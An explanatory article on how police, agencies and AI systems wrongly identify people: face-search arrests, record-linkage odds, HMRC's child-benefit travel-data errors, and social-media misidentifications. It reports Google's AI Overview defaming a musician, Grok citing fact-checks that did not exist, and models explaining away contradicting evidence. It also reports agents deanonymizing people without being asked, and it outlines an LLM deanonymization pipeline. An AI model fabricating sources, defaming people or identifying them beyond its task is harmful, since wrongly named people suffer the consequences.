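In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams at home, in front of his family, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. A face search had picked out his driving licence photo, and a witness had then chosen him from a line-up. *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026) describes how police held him overnight before showing him two stills from the shop's camera. Williams told them he was not the man in the pictures. He spent about 30 hours in custody.

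Detroit's police department already had a rule against treating a match as an identification. The ACLU's *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* (2024) quotes the policy, which the department adopted in September 2019, four months before the arrest. The policy described a search result as an investigative lead and required "further investigation". The officers could have thought the line-up met that requirement.

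The same sequence of a face search followed by a line-up led Detroit police to arrest Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking in February 2023. She was eight months pregnant, and security footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. After her case became public, Detroit's police chief acknowledged that going straight from a search to a line-up could taint the line-up by presenting the person who looks most like the suspect. Williams's lawsuit ended in a settlement in 2024. Detroit officers may no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a face search and a line-up, and Indiana has a similar law.

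### Robert Dillon

On 2 November 2023 a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. The following account of the investigation comes mainly from the ACLU complaint, which the defendants have yet to answer at trial.

An officer used his phone to photograph the security footage on a computer screen. The man's face in the footage was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the search, and the ACLU believes he used these photos or similar ones. He reported that Robert Dillon, who fished for crabs in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away, was a "93% match on facial features". The ACLU believes the sergeant didn't say how many other candidates the search returned or what they scored.

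The investigating officer phoned Dillon the same day. Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. The officer said he was convinced it was Dillon.

In January the restaurant's manager picked Dillon from six photos and wrote that she was 100 per cent sure. She had earlier described the suspect as a regular customer. Dillon lives 300 miles away and is very unlikely to be a regular, so if her description was correct, she probably picked the wrong man. The officer also asked for data from number plate cameras, which had recorded neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the time of the incident. This is weaker evidence that he wasn't there, because he could have travelled in another vehicle or missed the cameras.

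According to the complaint, the warrant application included the 93 per cent figure and the line-up, but not the distance, the "regular customer" remark, the phone call or the plate search. A judge signed the warrant on 1 August 2024, and a sheriff's deputy arrested Dillon that month. Prosecutors dropped the case within weeks. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* says Dillon had sent prosecutors text messages indicating he had spent an ordinary day at work.

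Three obvious checks might have identified the real suspect. The ACLU says police never asked McDonald's for its mobile order or payment records, never looked for better footage of the regular customer from earlier visits, and never showed the girl any photos.

### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks in the Fargo area of North Dakota. Investigators ran a face search, which returned Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, as a possible match. US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint in July while she was babysitting four children. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that she spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota. She had never been there, and bank records showed she was more than 1,200 miles away at the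 time of the fraud. She got out on Christmas Eve, after her lawyer produced the records, but by then she had lost her home, car and dog.

In September 2026 Lipps sued the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million. She alleges that the search used the photo on the fake card, not the security footage, and that the detective did not disclose this. If so, even a correct match would only have shown whose face was on the card, and a fraudster might use a photo of somebody who looks like her. Police would still have needed to compare Lipps with the woman at the bank counter. According to the lawsuit, Lipps didn't fit that woman's description.

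The lawsuit also claims that Fargo's police had no policy on face recognition at the time. It says that police in neighbouring West Fargo considered the search results insufficient to support charges. If this is right, two forces drew opposite conclusions from the same kind of evidence, and the difference can't be due to the software.

### Alvi Choudhury

In England, Thames Valley Police were investigating a burglary in Milton Keynes. A search of the Police National Database matched a security camera still to Alvi Choudhury, who lived about 100 miles away in Southampton. Hampshire Police arrested him at Thames Valley's request and held him for nearly ten hours. The officers who came to interview him quickly agreed that he was not the man in the picture. His solicitor, Gould, gives this account in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*.

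Choudhury had no convictions. His photo was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him more than four years before the burglary. A false accusation can therefore make another more likely by putting the person's face in the database for later searches.

Gould cites Home Office results from December 2025 in which searches produced false positives for 5.3 per cent of Asian men and none of the white men. The rate was 5.2 per cent for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1 per cent for those aged 41 to 76. These figures make a false match in Choudhury's case less surprising, but they don't explain why nobody compared the two faces properly before sending officers to his home. The College of Policing, which sets standards for forces in England and Wales, had already said in its guidance that matches were only investigative leads.

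### Nine, a dozen or fifteen

Published counts of wrongful arrests in the United States differ. The Federation of American Scientists reported at least nine as of March 2026. In June, CBS News reported over a dozen in *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026). The ACLU gave a figure of 15 in the complaint it filed in July.

Most of the difference comes from timing. No official body keeps a register, so people count the cases that have reached the news. Maryland's mistake about Kimberlee Williams led to her arrest in June 2021, but the public didn't hear of it until April 2026. By the ACLU's dates, at least eleven cases were public by the end of March 2026, so the Federation's nine was probably an older figure. Yu and Wessler listed 14 people in April. The fifteenth seems to be Jalil Richardson of North Carolina, whose case became public in June. He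 spent nearly three months in jail after a search by the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, which had also run Dillon's. (Biometric Update calls Dillon the fifteenth, but he was already on the April list.)

The count of fifteen is also too low if the claims in some pending lawsuits are true. The April list leaves out Harvey Eugene Murphy Jr., who sued over an arrest in Houston, and Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested in 2024 over a bad cheque in Kentucky. Other people may never learn that a face search led police to them. Yu and Wessler say that in Kimberlee Williams's case, police didn't tell the court about the face search when they applied for a warrant.

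### Does the fault lie with the police?

Face searches do solve crimes. The Federation reports that New York's police made 2,878 arrests with the help of face recognition in the first five years, and that police in New Delhi used it to identify almost 3,000 missing children. But not every arrest leads to a conviction, and dividing the fifteen known mistakes nationwide by the number of arrests would give a misleadingly low error rate, because nobody checks every arrest and many mistakes may never become public.

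The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs FACES, told ABC News that search results are "never 'matches'" and that its training makes this clear (*Man sues law enforcement*, 2026). It argued that liability for Dillon's arrest rests solely with any officer who relied on his photo appearing in the results. Biometric Update also regards the case as a failure to follow procedure.

The cases largely support this view. A detective who looked could have found Dillon's distance from the restaurant, Woodruff's pregnancy and Lipps's bank records. The quality of the program may not have been the main problem. According to Biometric Update, FACES runs software from Idemia. ID Tech's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026) says the company reported coming first in every mugshot test, including one with 12 million people. However, an agency may be running an older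 version, which Grother lists as a risk.

However, even if the officers are to blame, it isn't safe to rely on them to catch the program's mistakes. The Federation points out that programs are often better than people at comparing faces, and that the errors occur on difficult pictures, so a human reviewer may be unable to correct them. Written warnings haven't been enough either. Detroit and Jacksonville Beach had policies saying that a result was only a lead, but their officers still treated the resemblance as proof.

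Detroit's rule since the settlement is more specific. It bars warrants based on a particular combination of evidence, and officers can no longer satisfy it by arranging a line-up. It would have ruled out the warrant for Williams and, if Florida had had the same rule, the one for Dillon. It may be less effective against a detective who compares the pictures himself and calls that corroboration, as police did with Kimberlee Williams. OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes*, an AI-generated summary, reports that Detroit's searches have fallen by 91 per cent since 2023. Fewer searches should mean fewer false leads, but the figure doesn't show how many useful leads Detroit has lost. Some wrongful arrests took years to come to light, so it is too early to conclude that they have stopped.

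A federal court in Kentucky considered the same problem in Osorio's lawsuit. On 30 August 2024, a man with a suspected fake Texas driving licence tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence. *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026) reports that a detective's search returned an old booking photo of Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and the Facebook profile of a different man. At least one result had to be wrong. The lawsuit doesn't explain why the detective settled on Osorio. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank.

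In November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes his view that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". At this stage, he also denied the detective qualified immunity, which shields officials from lawsuits unless they broke clearly established law. He saw good reason to think that no one would have issued the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he arrived at Osorio's name.

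The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided whether Osorio's account is true. The quoted passage also does not define corroboration. There was allegedly none in Osorio's case, but the Jacksonville Beach officer had a witness who was 100 per cent sure.

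## Matching records to the right person

Most records identify people by a name or an account, so an investigator has to decide which records describe the same person. Database specialists call this record linkage. Banks use it to check customers against sanctions lists, and governments use it to compare one agency's files with another's. A program can make a false link, attaching a stranger's record to somebody, or a missed link, failing to connect two records of the same person. Either mistake can lead to a false accusation.

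### Comparing, weighing and deciding

A linkage program first compares two records field by field. It has to tolerate small differences, because one clerk writes "Liz" and another "Elizabeth", typists swap digits, and some people change their surname when they marry.

The program then weighs each agreement. The standard method, which statisticians developed in the 1950s and 1960s, gives each agreement a likelihood ratio, which is higher for rarer values. Suppose surnames agree in 95 per cent of the pairs that belong to one person. If 1 person in 100 has the surname Smith, two records that share it have a ratio of 0.95 / 0.01 = 95. If 1 person in 100,000 has the surname Lind, the ratio is 95,000. Agreement on sex has a ratio of only about 2. A disagreement lowers the odds that the records belong to one person, sometimes only slightly, as when records made five years apart have different addresses,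 because people move house.

Finally, the program multiplies the ratios and compares the result with a threshold. Many systems have two thresholds. They link pairs above the upper one, reject pairs below the lower one, and send the rest to a human reviewer.

One false link tends to lead to others. Once a program has merged two people's records, the combined profile contains both people's addresses, employers and phone numbers, so new records about either person will match it.

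### How many people share a name and a birth date

Suppose a country has 100 million people and 1 in 10,000 of them has the name David Smith. That makes 10,000 David Smiths. Over 80 years there are about 29,200 possible birth dates, so the expected number of other people with a given David Smith's name and birth date is:

10,000 / 29,200 ≈ 0.34

Nearly three in ten David Smiths therefore have a namesake born on the same day.

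Suppose police have a David Smith's name and birth date and look for him in a database that definitely includes him. Because of typing errors, his own entry agrees on both fields with probability 0.92. Anyone else's entry agrees with probability 1 in 292 million (10,000 × 29,200). The likelihood ratio is about 270 million, but a match may still not be conclusive, because the prior odds depend on how many people are in the database.

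| People in the database | Name | Expected strangers who match | Chance that a match is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | David Smith | 0.0000003 | Over 99.9999% |
| 100 million | David Smith | 0.34 | 73% |
| 100 million | Mara Lind (ten in the country) | 0.0003 | Over 99.9% |

A fixed threshold has the same problem. Suppose a program links any pair with a ratio above 1 million. For a pair that only just passes, the odds are about 10,000 to 1 that the match is right in a database of 100 people, but about 100 to 1 that it is wrong in a database of 100 million. The threshold would have to be a million times higher in the larger database to give the same odds.

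Even 73 per cent is probably too high for David Smith. Names go in and out of fashion, and if his was five times as common in the year he was born, the expected number of strangers rises to 1.7 and the chance that a match is right falls to 35 per cent. If there is only a 10 per cent chance that he is in the database, the original 73 per cent falls to about 21 per cent. Birth dates also cluster. Officials often enter 1 January for people who have no record of their birth date, and twins share a surname, a birth date and often an address.

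### Ashley MacIsaac

In December 2025, Canadian news outlets reported that Google's AI Overview, a summary that appears above the search results, had described the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender. MacIsaac later sued Google, claiming the summary falsely said that he had been convicted of sexual assault, internet luring involving a child and assault causing bodily harm, and that he was on the national sex offender registry (Powless, 2026, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*). Global News reported that MacIsaac attributed the errors to articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name. The Sipekne'katik First Nation had cancelled his performance because of the claims, and apologised publicly.

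A shared surname is weak evidence, especially in a region where many families have it. A linkage program that also compared the two men's ages, home towns and occupations would probably have distinguished them. Google said only that its features sometimes "misinterpret web content or miss some context". One plausible explanation is that the system never compared the men. A program that gathers pages for a search and summarizes them together may treat every page as being about the person searched for.

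Google's AI summaries still mixed up the two men after its first correction. The Globe and Mail found that searching for MacIsaac's name alone no longer produced an AI biography, but adding a town connected to the other man produced a summary with the false claim that MacIsaac had been "convicted of sexual assault". The town should have counted as evidence that the conviction belonged to someone else. That summary later disappeared too. National Post's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026) reports that by May 2026, AI Overviews for the musician's name mentioned the removed errors, and a search for the other man's offences returned a warning about the mix-up. MacIsaac dropped the $1.5 million lawsuit in July, so no court has decided whether Google was liable.

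### Linking pseudonymous accounts to people

Older linkage programs need tidy fields such as a surname and a birth date. Language models can also compare free text, so they can link accounts whose owners never gave their names. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, using 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. The 987 people had publicly linked their own accounts, so the researchers knew the correct matches. Before the test, they removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts.

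Their program has four steps:

1. A language model summarises each person's posts as a description of their work, interests and circumstances.
2. The program converts the descriptions into lists of numbers and finds the 100 forum accounts most similar to a given LinkedIn profile.
3. A language model picks one of the 100 or abstains, and a stronger model checks the choice.
4. The stronger model gives a confidence score, and the program reports the match only if the score is above a threshold.

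Recall is the share of people with a matching account whom the program links correctly. Precision is the share of reported matches that are correct. The table gives recall for different numbers of accounts, with the threshold set each time for 90 per cent precision.

| Accounts searched | Recall of the full program | Recall of the similarity search alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 100 | 82.0% | 74.0% |
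| 1,000 | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 40.3% |
| 30,000 | 59.0% | 35.1% |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | 26.6% |
| 1 million (estimate) | 45.1% | 12.1% |
| 10 million (estimate) | 36.2% | 0% |
| 100 million (estimate) | 27.4% | 0% |

The estimates extend the measured trend, in which recall falls by about nine percentage points each time the number of accounts grows tenfold. The estimate for the largest pool is very rough because that pool is more than a thousand times the size of any the researchers tested.

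People are also easier to match when they have written more. In a second experiment, Lermen and colleagues matched people's comments in a general film forum on Reddit with their comments in more specialised ones, using only their opinions about films. At 90 per cent precision, recall was 3.1 per cent for people who had discussed one film in both places and 48.1 per cent for those who had discussed ten or more.

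### The people wrongly named

At 90 per cent precision, one reported match in ten is wrong. With 89,000 accounts, the program would link about 545 of the 987 people correctly and attribute a stranger's posts to about 60 others. Raising the threshold to 99 per cent precision would cut the 60 to four or five, and recall was still 45.1 per cent in the main test. (Lermen and colleagues also give a figure of 33.0 per cent for what seems to be the same setting, so the cost of the stricter threshold is unclear.)

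As with a face search, a wrong match often looks convincing because the program picked it for its resemblance. A shared city or profession therefore isn't additional evidence that the records belong to the same person.

These precision figures also depend on everyone in the search having an account to find. Suppose a program links 55 per cent of people who have an account to the right one and 6 per cent to a wrong one, and also links 6 per cent of people who have no account to someone else's. If everyone has an account, precision is 90 per cent. If only 1 person in 100 does, 10,000 searches will produce 55 correct links and 600 wrong ones, and precision will be about 8 per cent.

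The researchers argue that a high enough threshold solves this. In a third experiment, they split Reddit users' histories into an earlier and a later half, and calculated that their method would still find about 9 per cent of matchable users at 90 per cent precision even if only 1 user in 10,000 had a match. But they had tested it on only 5,000 users without a match, and the calculation depends on the method having falsely identified none of them, because a single error would have pushed precision far below 90 per cent. By the approximation used earlier for test calls, zero errors in 5,000 trials cannot rule out a true error rate as high as 3 in 5,000. At that rate, 100,000 searches would find about one person correctly and name about 60 wrongly.

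Lermen and colleagues gave an AI agent descriptions of 338 Hacker News users, without names, and let it search the web, at a cost of $1 to $4 per user. It named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, and abstained on almost all the rest. They expect the agent to identify a smaller share of people who try to hide their identity, but see no reason for wrong guesses to become more frequent. Even if they're right, a larger share of the names it gave would be wrong. If the agent still named the wrong person in 7.4 per cent of cases (25 out of 338) but the right one in only 10 per cent, more than four in ten of its identifications would be false.

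### Confidence and contradictions

Wen and Li (2026) ran a similar test on newer models in *AgentDoxx*. They had a language model write 822 fictional interviews using public facts about real people, removed direct identifiers, and asked other models to identify each interviewee. The five best set-ups, which included Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Terra, were right 47 to 48 per cent of the time.

The models' own confidence was a useful filter. In six set-ups with web search, 18 to 45 per cent of all the names the models suggested were right, but 89 to 97 per cent of those marked "high" or "very high" were. However, the reliability of these labels varied with the model and with whether it had web search. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 97 per cent of the time when its confidence was "very high" but only 44 per cent when it was "high". DeepSeek-V4 Flash's "very high" answers were right 99 per cent of the time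 with web search and 55 per cent without it. An agency that calibrated this model with search and later ran it offline would trust far too many wrong names.

Wen and Li also replaced some identifying details in a sample of the interviews with false ones. Accuracy fell by about half, but several models attributed the contradictions to transcription errors and kept their original candidate. That was often correct in this test because the researchers had planted the false details, but in an investigation, a detail that doesn't fit may be the only sign that the candidate is innocent.

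In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents sometimes linked anonymous records to individuals even when the task didn't call for it, although they did so more often when asked. A manager who asks an agent to summarise anonymous staff complaints might therefore get back the name of a supposed author, with no indication of how often such matches are wrong.

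### What a missing record shows

Investigators also draw conclusions from records they can't find, such as inferring that nobody made a call because the phone company has no record of it. A missing record is evidence that an event didn't happen only to the extent that the event would have left a record.

Suppose a travel database contains 98 per cent of return journeys to a country. A family that stayed abroad will have no return record, and a family that came home has a 2 per cent chance of having none. The likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.02 = 50, so a missing record is fairly strong evidence that the family stayed abroad. But if the family would have returned by a route that the database doesn't cover, it would have no record whether it came home or not. The ratio is then 1, and the missing record is not evidence for either possibility. An investigator therefore needs to know whether this family's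 return would have been recorded, as well as how complete the database is on average.

A missed link can have the same effect as missing data. If an airline spells a passenger's name differently on her outward and return flights, a program with strict matching rules may link only the first record to her. Her return is in the database, but the program will report that she never came back.

### British child benefit

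HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, who generally have to live in the UK. Some move abroad without telling HMRC. To find them, the Home Office compared HMRC's list of claimants with flight records and returned the names of those who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) examines the results.

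In 2024 HMRC ran a pilot with a random sample of 200,000 claimants. It investigated 4,183 matches and found 2,245 claimants ineligible. The other 1,938 were eligible or had payroll records showing they were still working in the UK. The travel data had wrongly flagged only about 1 per cent of the claimants not found ineligible, but these people made up 46 per cent of the matches investigated because few claimants had moved abroad.

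The Home Office had told HMRC that the travel data could not establish residence on its own. In the pilot, experienced staff checked payroll records first and ruled out people who still had a job in Britain. When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, it had only temporary staff available, decided that the check was too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. The travel data also now covered five years instead of one, which HMRC hadn't planned and noticed only after the expansion had begun. Staff stopped each claimant's payments as soon as they opened an enquiry, and by the end of October they had done this to 23,794 people.

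Many returns were missing for ordinary reasons. The data covered only flights, so a family that flew out and came back by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel appeared to still be abroad. Airlines supply passengers' details before departure, so someone who cancelled at the last minute could have a record of leaving but none of returning. There are no routine passport checks on the land border between Ireland and Northern Ireland. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* describes a Belfast mother who flew to Italy for a short break and came home through Dublin. HMRC wrote to her, "we have no record of your return".

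Simon Pilbrow took his family to Vienna for five days in 2023 and flew through Heathrow in both directions, but HMRC had no record of his return, according to The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*. The record of his return may not have been linked to him, since the National Audit Office lists misattributed travel records among the faults. The pilot's 12-month limit would have excluded such an old trip.

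Before it stopped anyone's payments, HMRC could have measured how often the travel data missed a return journey. Payroll records identify people who were certainly working in Britain after a trip, and the share of them with no recorded return journey is an estimate of that rate. HMRC would have needed separate estimates for groups such as residents of Northern Ireland, for whom the share is likely to be much higher.

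By April 2026 HMRC had decided nearly all the cases.

| Outcome | Pilot | 2025 expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Ineligible | 54% | 38% |
| Eligible after an enquiry | 34% | 37% |
| Cleared by a payroll check | 13% | 22% |
| Not yet decided | 0% | 3% |

In the expansion, 14,156 people (59 per cent) had lost their payments even though they were eligible or had a job in Britain. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17,000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) gave a higher figure in January. HMRC may have restored some payments and later decided the claimants were ineligible, or the two counts may use different definitions.

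The 38 per cent is uncertain too. In January, about 5,600 of the people whose payments HMRC had stopped had not answered its letters or calls. HMRC took this to mean that they had left the country, again drawing a conclusion from a missing record, but someone who has moved within Britain probably won't answer a letter sent to their old address either. If HMRC later counted most of these people as ineligible, they would make up more than half of the 9,010 in that category. HMRC may also have counted some ineligible people as eligible, because from late October it let people confirm by phone that they lived in Britain, without sending documents.

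HMRC told the auditors that staff, not an automated system, had made each decision to stop payments. But without the payroll check, those staff had little evidence beyond the travel data when they opened an enquiry. HMRC estimates that the expansion saved £60 million. It has paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200 in compensation.

The scheme resumed in March 2026 with 50 new cases a week. The travel data now includes ferries and the Channel Tunnel, staff check payroll records first, and claimants have a month to reply before HMRC stops any money.

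## Social media posts and repeated claims

A social media post contains whatever its author chose to write, which may be a joke, a guess or a copy of somebody else's guess. Before treating a post as evidence of an event, an investigator needs to know who wrote it, whether the author meant it literally, whether the author saw the event and when the event happened.

### Authors, jokes and dates

An account's owner chooses its name and picture, so these don't prove who runs it. On 10 September 2025 a gunman killed the American activist Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah. An X account called Fox 11 Reno then named Michael Mallinson, a 77-year-old retired banker in Toronto, as the killer. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Canadian man falsely named as Charlie Kirk’s shooter on social media* (2025) reports that the account was not connected to the Fox television station in Reno. Until late 2024 it had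 used a different username and posted only in Spanish, and it apparently existed to draw readers to a website that earned money from advertising. Anyone who scrolled back through its posts could have become suspicious, but other users repeated the claim and gave their source as "Fox", so people who saw their posts couldn't tell which account to check.

A watermark can also mislead people about where an image came from. After Charlie Kirk was shot, people used AI to sharpen the FBI's photos of the suspect, and some of the new pictures carried the logo of a Utah television station. According to FOX 13 News' *Stop sharing fake, AI-generated photos of Charlie Kirk shooting suspect*, the station had neither made nor distributed them. Presumably somebody had given the AI tool a copy of the photo that carried the station's logo.

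Even when a post's author is known, the words may be a quotation. Larry Bushart, a retired police officer in Tennessee, spent 37 days in jail over a meme he posted after Kirk's death. It showed Donald Trump with the words "We have to get over it" and the caption "This seems relevant today". FIRE's *Larry Bushart v. Perry County* explains that Trump had said this about a January 2024 shooting at Perry High School in Iowa, and the meme named that shooting as the subject of the quotation. But Bushart had posted it in a Facebook group for Perry County, Tennessee, and some people read it as a threat to Perry County High School, NewsChannel 5 reports. A magistrate set bail at $2 million, which Bushart could not pay. The charge was later dropped, and he received $835,000, according to KTVU's *Man jailed over Charlie Kirk Facebook post wins $835,000 settlement*. The settlement did not require the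 sheriff or an investigator to admit wrongdoing.

People made that mistake without any software, but a program that looks for threatening words near the name of a local school could easily repeat it. In August 2023 the monitoring program Gaggle flagged a 13-year-old Tennessee girl's message to friends, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's". WPLN reports that her friends had been teasing her about her tan and calling her "Mexican", and that one of them had just asked about her plans for Thursday. Police arrested her before the school day ended. According to the family's lawsuit, which WUSF (2025) describes, officers interrogated and strip-searched her and kept her in detention overnight. Her mother called the comments "wrong" and "stupid" but said the context showed they were not a threat. The program identified the message and its sender correctly, but whether the message was a threat depended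 on what came earlier in the chat, so a system that passes on a flagged sentence should also pass on the earlier messages.

A post's date shows when it was posted, so an investigator who takes it as the date of the event may mistake old footage for new. Chatbots also make the opposite mistake. That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”* describes how Grok dated a video from October 2025 to 2017. Grok cited "multiple fact-checks" that did not exist, and a correction that an X user had proposed but which had not passed the site's checks. Full Fact reported that Grok also mistook a police video of a Unite the Kingdom rally for footage of a 2020 anti-lockdown protest. An investigator who relied on such an answer would discard genuine evidence.

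It can be hard to tell where someone posting a claim on social media got it. Someone who writes that the police have named a suspect may have heard an officer say so, read a transcript by somebody who was listening, or seen another post.

### Sunil Tripathi

In April 2013 two brothers, Dzhokhar and Tamerlan Tsarnaev, bombed the Boston Marathon. Three days later the FBI published pictures of two unnamed suspects. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Sunil Tripathi body found; Brown student was misidentified in Boston bombing*, users of Reddit and Twitter thought one of them looked like Sunil Tripathi, a 22-year-old student who had been missing for a month. His family had set up a Facebook page hoping he would see it. That evening the page filled with hateful messages, and they took it down.

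At about three in the morning, posts appeared saying that police had named Tripathi over their radio. CJR's *A closer look at the man wrongfully accused* (2015) traces this to a tweet that listed two suspects, "Mike Mulugeta" and Sunil Tripathi. Nobody on the radio had mentioned Tripathi. An officer had mentioned someone called Mulugeta in connection with something else, spelling out the name as "M as in Mike, Mulugeta", and a listener took Mike for the first name.

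The tweet was persuasive partly because half of it had some basis. Anyone who had been listening might remember the name Mulugeta and assume they had missed Tripathi's. The tweet also seemed to officially confirm what had been only a supposed resemblance. But Tripathi's name had been circulating online for hours, and the person who wrote the tweet most likely got it from there, in which case the tweet only repeated the rumour it seemed to confirm.

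Some of what Reddit users posted that night was accurate. CJR interviewed Marcus DiPaola, a freelance photographer who used their transcripts of police radio to find and photograph an FBI search. A success like this gives people a reason to trust a source, but a suspect's name is harder to check than the location of a search, which a photographer can confirm by going there.

Journalists then repeated the claim as fact. Tripathi's sister told GBH (2013) that she received more than 58 media calls between 3:00 and 4:11. In one voicemail, a reporter told her that the police scanner had identified her brother as a potential suspect. The family could not easily confirm or deny this because they didn't know where he was. The police or a recording of the radio traffic could have confirmed whether an officer had named him. Later that morning, the FBI named the Tsarnaevs. Tripathi had killed himself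 on 16 March, a month before the bombing, but his body was not found until 23 April.

### Two men called Steve Grove

On 7 January 2026 a masked agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Nicole Good in Minneapolis. X users uploaded frames from a bystander's video and asked Grok to remove the agent's mask. Grok returned pictures of a bare-faced man in the same tactical gear. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) describes several versions, including one of the man smiling.

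By the next morning, people had linked the face to the name Steve Grove. *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that at least two men with that name faced an outpouring of anger. One was the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*. The other, a gun shop owner in Springfield, Missouri, told reporters that he had never been to Minnesota, did not work for ICE and had hair 20 inches long. Meta removed his personal Facebook account and quickly rejected his appeal.

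Nobody has established where the name came from. Gizmodo suggested that people had run the generated faces through face recognition, or that the rumour had started with the publisher's name. Tuquero notes that the gun shop owner resembles the man in the pictures. A face search would explain the resemblance, since it ranks a real person as the closest match even when the face is generated.

Several news outlets identified the agent as Jonathan Ross, although federal officials did not confirm it. Vice President JD Vance had said publicly that a car dragged the same agent in June, and the details Vance gave matched a court filing that named Ross. Other people could check this match against the filing, and it did not depend on what the agent looked like under his mask.

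### Why sharpening invents detail

When a camera or an editing program shrinks a photo, it replaces each block of pixels with a single pixel that is roughly their average. Four neighbouring pixels with brightness 0, 0, 200 and 200 have an average of 100, but so do 200, 200, 0 and 0, and so do four pixels of 100. Somebody who has only the small image can't tell whether the original had an edge there, or which side was dark.

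The uncertainty grows quickly with enlargement. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) presents a program that can enlarge a face 32 times in each direction, turning each original pixel into 1,024. The blurry picture gives only the average of those 1,024 pixels, with no information about how they differ.

Older programs for sharpening faces were trained to minimise the average squared error of each pixel. This favours the average of all the realistic faces that fit the blurry picture, which is itself blurred. PULSE instead searches the faces that an image generator can produce for one that shrinks to the blurry picture, and its result is sharp because it is a single face. Menon and colleagues showed that visibly different faces could shrink to the same small image, so a match between a shrunken result and the original picture shows only that the face is possible.

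A mask leaves the software with even less information, because the covered pixels show nothing of the mouth or chin except perhaps their outline. The software has to fill in these features based on other people's faces.

Cooper and Farid (2026), in *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification*, measured how closely faces restored by chatbots match the originals. They used a face recognition program that scores similarity from −1 to 1. Two real photos of the same person scored 0.71 on average, and photos of two different people of the same sex and race scored 0.04. The researchers then cut off the lower half of 400 faces and had chatbots restore it. Compared with the original photos, the restored faces averaged 0.52 for Gemini and 0.34 for ChatGPT. Grok, which they tested on 80 of the faces, averaged 0.51.

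They repeated the test with photos of 91 US senators wearing real masks. With the threshold set for one false match in a million, 52.3 per cent of the generated unmasked faces failed to match the right senator, compared with about 0.005 per cent for pairs of real photos. The generated faces retain some information, since nearly half still matched, but too little for a search. At that threshold, a search of the Florida gallery would return the right person only about half the time if he was in it, and would also return about 38 strangers each time. An unknown agent might fare worse than a senator, whose unmasked face the models may have seen in training.

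Repeated attempts produce different faces. When Cooper and Farid had ChatGPT unmask the same senator 100 times, the scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.54. Someone who already has a suspect can therefore keep generating faces until one looks like that suspect, then present the resemblance as a discovery.

In the Kirk case, the Washington County Sheriff's Office in Utah was fooled by a sharpened picture of the suspect, which it shared as a "much clearer image". FOX 13 News pointed out that the picture showed a watch found in none of the FBI's photos. The office added a warning but declined to delete the post. PolitiFact found that Grok had also replaced the flag design on the man's shirt with random shapes, and that another request for better quality produced a lookalike of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Jim Bueermann, a former police chief, told FOX 13 News that such pictures might discourage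 people who recognised the real suspect from calling, if he didn't look like the more widely shared fake.

### Five reports or five copies

Thousands of posts accused Mallinson of killing Kirk, and one had nearly three million views. To see how much evidence such repetition provides, suppose that five accounts accuse Mara Lind of selling her employer's patient list. Suppose also that someone with their own information is four times as likely to make the accusation if it is true as if it is false, and that the prior odds of it being true are 1 to 100.

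If each author has separate information, the likelihood ratios multiply:

4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024

If four of the authors simply copied the fifth, each copy has a ratio of 1, because a person who repeats whatever they read would have repeated a false accusation just as readily as a true one. The combined ratio is then:

4 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 4

| The five posts | Combined ratio | Probability that the accusation is true |
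|---|---|---|
| Five independent reports | 1,024 | 91% |
| Two independent reports and three copies | 16 | 14% |
| One report and four copies | 4 | 4% |

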